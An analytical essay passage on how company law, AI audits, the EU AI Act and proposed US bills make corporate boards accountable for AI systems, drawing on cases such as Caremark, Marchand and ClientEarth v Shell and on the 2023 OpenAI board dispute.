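An auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to be lenient. Carrier proposes separating auditing from advice to address this. He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that advised Enron on moving risks off its balance sheet and then audited the result. Under ForHumanity's rules, a firm may not audit and advise the same client within 12 months, and auditors and consultants may not keep sending each other business. Auditors are also liable if they certify a company that doesn't comply, and ForHumanity can inspect their working papers.

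Rules like these have begun to spread. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) described AI auditing as an industry without agreed standards or official certification bodies. In 2025 came ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for firms that certify how companies manage AI. It bars those firms from consulting on AI management systems, as NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) records.

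The separation would have stopped Arthur Andersen from playing both roles, but the client would still pay the auditor, who might lose next year's work by failing the client this year. ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* answers the Enron objection by saying that Enron was an extreme outlier and that thousands of audits pass without incident. That is weak reassurance, because an audit can also pass without incident when the auditor misses something.

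Box-ticking is harder to prevent because so much of the evidence consists of documents. A company can satisfy a "should" rule by writing down why it didn't follow the rule. It also defines, in its contract with the auditor, which system the audit covers. To limit this, ForHumanity's manual rejects high-level policies as proof that a company has done something, and forbids defining the system in a way that would mislead the public. Publishing the findings also helps. In *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the audit firm of that name says it publishes summaries of its hiring-tool audits, which makes it easier for applicants to contest the results.

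An auditor could confirm that the company in the example has four trained reviewers who check 288 applications a day, and could test whether 60 is an accurate count of the tool's mistakes. That would give the directors the outside judgement they lack. But Carrier leaves such thresholds to each company's values, within the law, so a company could pass the audit and keep missing 51 people a day unless its board decided this was too many.

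## Company law, stakeholders and outside regulation

Santacaterina appeals to directors' consciences and to their interest in profit. If neither persuades a board to act, someone else must be able to force it to, and company law gives surprisingly few people that power.

### What UK directors must consider

In the UK, where Santacaterina is based, section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The members are usually its shareholders. In doing so, directors must "have regard" to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. This list includes most of the company's stakeholders, who are all those affected by its decisions.

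A duty to have regard to people's interests is much weaker than a duty to protect them. A board can discuss what its hiring tool does to applicants, decide that the savings matter more, and still comply. The official commentary on the *Companies Act 2006* calls this principle "enlightened shareholder value". It warns directors against paying lip service to the list, but adds that a director acting in good faith can't be liable for a flaw in the process that made no difference to the decision. Directors who forgot to consider the applicants could therefore argue in their defence that they would have bought the tool anyway.

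Section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006* sets a minimum standard of care and skill for anyone in the director's role, and a higher one for a director who knows more. A former data scientist who approved the tool without asking about its error rate would be judged more strictly than a former shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper could not use ignorance as a defence either. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, courts traditionally expected no more skill than the director's own knowledge and experience would suggest.

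The bigger obstacle is enforcement, which is left to the shareholders, whom section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* already favours. Under section 170, directors owe these duties to the company, so a rejected applicant can't sue them for neglecting section 172. A shareholder can ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf. The environmental group ClientEarth tried this against Shell's directors over climate change, and the High Court refused twice in 2023. Cleary Gottlieb's *High Court Dismisses ClientEarth Claim Against Shell Board of Directors* describes a court reluctant even to examine whether the board had given proper regard to other stakeholders. The case summary *ClientEarth v Board of Directors of Shell* records that the High Court thought the members' general meeting a better place to judge the directors. The Court of Appeal ended the case that November.

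### Caremark and Marchand

In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the duty of oversight comes largely from a 1996 case, *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Prosecutors had charged Caremark, a health care company, over payments to people who referred patients to it. The company paid $98.5 million to private insurers alone, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the loss.

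The judge held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for giving them timely information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. But they are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure", such as never trying to set up a system. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and thought a demanding test for liability probably helped shareholders because it made good people more willing to serve on boards. Caremark's directors already had a working compliance committee, so he considered the case against them extremely weak.

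The facts of the 2019 case *Marchand II v. Barnhill* were more favorable to the shareholder. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria. Eight people fell ill, three of whom died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process for discussing food safety and no arrangement for hearing about problems. The lower court dismissed the claim, partly because the company had a sanitation manual and managers reported regularly on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal and let the case go ahead, but did not find the directors liable. The law firm Morris James concludes in *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* that the bar for such claims is high but "not insurmountable".

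A shareholder must also get past the board, usually by showing that too many directors are unable to judge fairly whether the company should sue. The opinion on the Delaware Courts website shows that this can involve examining directors' personal ties. On a separate claim against two executives, the lower court found that directors with seven of the 15 votes were compromised, one short of the eight needed. The Supreme Court found that another director, Rankin, was compromised too. He had risen from administrative assistant to finance chief under the family that ran Blue Bell, and the family had led a fundraising effort that put his name on a college building. A shareholder suing over AI could spend years on similar questions before the case reached the company's use of AI.

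At a bank that lends mainly through software, the AI is about as central as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board with no way of learning about the AI's faults would be taking a real legal risk. A supermarket's hiring tool is less central to its business. Caremark is also mainly about obeying the law, and a company whose tool rejects good applicants by mistake breaks no law unless the tool discriminates on a ground such as sex or race. Because the judge left the level of detail in reports to the board's business judgement, directors who receive mediocre reports are probably safe from liability.

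Courts have become more receptive to these claims in recent years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, though a shareholder still has to show bad faith. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* argues that this leniency toward directors may no longer be defensible now that advanced analytics can help them foresee risks. If judges agreed, directors might face liability for failing to use AI, which is not the reform Santacaterina has in mind.

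### How closely should courts look?

Courts may also have to review decisions that directors made with AI's help. In *Ownership and Trust*, the Frankfurt law professor Katja Langenbucher (2025) proposes a test drawn from Delaware and German law. She uses "trust" to mean the freedom the law gives directors over a particular kind of decision, which is wide when they choose a strategy and very narrow when they comply with the law. "Ownership" is how far the directors made the decision themselves. Under her test, a court should examine a decision more closely when there is less trust or less ownership.

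Langenbucher gives an example of each combination. A "black-box" system is one whose reasoning nobody can explain.

| Kind of decision | Directors decide mostly for themselves | Directors rely heavily on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | Light review: AI prompts a business idea | Closer review: a black-box system prices a company's first share offering |
| Legal compliance and risk | Closer review: an explainable system supports risk management | Closest review: a black-box system assesses compliance |

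Her longer examples are a drug company and a bank. The drug company's board is considering an investment in research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. This is an ordinary business risk. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, what it would cost to check them and how much the company would lose if they were wrong, but they don't need to know how AlphaFold made them.

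A bank wants to use a black-box system to decide who gets a loan. Its programmers tell the system to ignore sex and religion, but it may infer sex from first names, or religion from what people do on Saturdays. Langenbucher says the board can't treat possible discrimination as another business risk and weigh the expected profit against the chance of a lawsuit, because directors have no discretion to break the law. How much more the bank must do depends on how courts read discrimination law. One court might require only that the system never receive the forbidden data, while another might prohibit black-box lending altogether.

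This is more useful than the demand in Santacaterina's speaking-agency profile that boards should be able to explain their AI plans fully. In the hiring example, replacing recruiters with software to save money is a business judgement, which the board could make without understanding how the software ranks people. Whether the software treats women and men equally is a legal matter, so the board needs a good explanation or very thorough tests. But in ECGI's *Interview with Katja Langenbucher*, Langenbucher says the quality of the data may matter more than tools for explaining a prediction.

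Her test would be hard to apply in practice, though, because a court can't easily tell whether AI gave the directors an idea or made the decision for them, and a well-advised board will write minutes that suggest it only gave them an idea. German courts have partly addressed this problem for advice from human experts. In a 2011 case that Langenbucher discusses, directors had relied on a lawyer whose plan turned out to be illegal, and the court said that even directors without legal training should have checked that his advice was plausible. A court could similarly ask what a board did to challenge an AI system's prediction, and would learn more from that than from the minutes alone.

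### What the EU AI Act changes

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop or supply AI systems, and on deployers, which use them in their work. It doesn't regulate boards, but Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that it will affect how courts judge directors.

The argument is that courts defer to directors because the directors themselves made the decision, right or wrong, and that this reason weakens if opaque software effectively made it. The Act requires companies to assess risks, keep records and arrange human oversight of certain systems. Directors who took an interest in those systems will have records to prove it, and courts will find it harder to assume that other directors exercised any judgement.

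Montagnani and Passador call the resulting standards "AI due care" and "AI loyalty oversight". The first means knowing enough to ask the important questions. The second includes checking whose interests a tool serves, since the supplier may have designed it to serve its own. In the paper, they present both standards as new readings of old duties. This is easier to defend than their description of the standards as "two novel fiduciary duties" in *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, a summary for an Oxford law blog.

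They also make the existing law sound stricter than it is. The paper says the court in Marchand found that the directors had breached their duties, but the court made no such finding. The blog suggests that directors can be liable for a failure of oversight without bad faith, which contradicts Caremark. A more modest argument would be enough. Caremark requires boards to monitor whether the company obeys the law, and the AI Act adds to the law that companies must obey. A Delaware company that does business in the EU should therefore have a way to inform its board of breaches.

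Some of the Act's rules have bound deployers since 2 February 2025. They include bans on certain uses, such as inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and a duty to make sure staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission later proposed relaxing that duty.

For the hiring example, the most important duties are those for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a company should confirm the date in the current text. Montagnani and Passador also mention a duty to assess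 the system's effect on fundamental rights. This applies mainly to public bodies, firms that provide public services, and companies that score borrowers or price life and health insurance, so most private employers won't have to do the assessment.

A British company comes under the Act if people in the EU use its system or the system's results. A retailer that recruits only in Britain probably doesn't.

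### When profit and other people's interests conflict

None of this law would matter much if Santacaterina were right that a company earns most by acting on values everyone shares. Acting on those values is often profitable. A bank whose software turns away reliable borrowers loses the interest they would have paid, and customers who discover that a company has misused their data may leave. In such cases, a board that cares only about money has good reason to fix the problem.

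In the hiring example, however, the company's interests and the applicants' can conflict. If most of the tool's mistakes are near the cut-off, employing six reviewers instead of four rescues 11 more wrongly rejected applicants a day. But if the company has so many good applicants that it fills every vacancy equally well either way, the two extra reviewers cost it two salaries and earn it nothing. If it does without them, the harm falls on people who don't work for the company and will probably never learn what happened, so it loses none of their trust.

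Montagnani and Passador describe a similar case, in which an AI system gradually moves staff from rural areas to towns. Profit margins rise and the board is pleased. Months later, a parliamentary inquiry exposes the effect on the people left behind, and the directors can't explain how the system's settings were chosen. The board comes to regret its decision only because of the inquiry, without which the company would have kept both the extra profit and its reputation.

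Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that corporate directors and executives generally have little incentive to help anyone else at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect the directors and executives' pay depends heavily on the share price. They tested this on a 2019 statement in which the heads of large US companies promised to serve all their stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that told them who had approved the decision to sign, only one said that its board had. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives hadn't expected the promise to change much.

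The Oxford economist Colin Mayer replied that the choice between shareholders and stakeholders is a false one. He thinks companies should profit from solving people's problems, not from causing them, and should commit to this through their ownership, governance and pay. Santacaterina hopes for something similar, and it answers part of the criticism, because boards set executives' pay and can change what it rewards. But shareholders who dislike the change can still vote the directors out, so a board alone would find it difficult to escape the incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe.

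### Strine's case for outside rules

Leo Strine helped strengthen the duty of oversight through the Marchand opinion, which he wrote as Delaware's chief justice (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Yet in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he argues that companies won't use AI responsibly unless society constrains them from outside.

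He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone with a legitimate claim on it. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol among the products that companies have sold for profit despite the harm they did. He says shareholders in such companies often got back more than they invested, even where the company never made up for the damage. He compares business to a football match with a poor referee, where by the second half even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive.

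Good directors need outside rules too, because a retailer that pays for two extra reviewers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. A law that required both to meet the same standard would remove that disadvantage, and a conscientious board might welcome it.

Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. Later, courts could allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decisions alone. He would never accept ignorance of how the AI generally works as an excuse, and he would pass liability up a corporate group until it reached a company that could pay.

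Strict liability could slow the adoption of AI that is safer than people. A driverless taxi firm might halve accidents and still have to pay for every one that remained, while a human driver usually pays only when at fault. Strine's later defence would reduce this problem. His proposal does less for rejected job applicants, since nobody can claim compensation for a mistake they don't know about. They would need a rule requiring the company to look for its mistakes and tell the applicants affected.

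He still expects a lot from boards. Directors should ask how the company uses AI to make money, and a bank's directors should see its lending system as both a loan officer and a customer would. He would give the main risks of the business to a specialist committee instead of adding them to the audit committee's work, and would stop basing staff pay on sales alone. But he warns that companies spend heavily on politics to weaken regulation, so outside regulation depends partly on companies choosing not to undermine it.

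### The companies that build the models

Santacaterina writes mainly for companies that deploy AI. A retailer can stop using a hiring tool, but it can't retrain the tool's underlying model or prevent other companies from using it. The developers of the most capable models decide whether those models exist and who may have them, so a mistake by one developer's board can affect thousands of deployers.

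Six of these companies and their suppliers have now accepted something like her advice about outside audits. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

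Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so the developer's board would no longer make the final decision. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It comes closest to Strine's position, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. All three target the most advanced AI, so they would do little to regulate a supermarket's hiring tool.

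Even at an AI developer, the board may not be the one to decide whether to deploy a model. Under the Anthropic policy assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an additional oversight body, before going ahead. The directors can object at that point, but they would have to overrule a decision the chief executive had already made.

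OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023 how hard it can be to overrule a chief executive. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its board had a duty to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of any investor's profit. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

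The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't keep him out once the staff and the main investor had taken his side. The dispute was about candour, so it doesn't prove that a board would fail to stop a dangerous model. A fuller explanation might also have won the directors more support.

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, and the business has since changed its structure. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. OpenAI said at the time that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the mission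 when they decide questions of safety and security. This requirement is much clearer than section 172 is for a British board, but the staff can still threaten to leave, and they and the investors now own nearly three-quarters of the company.
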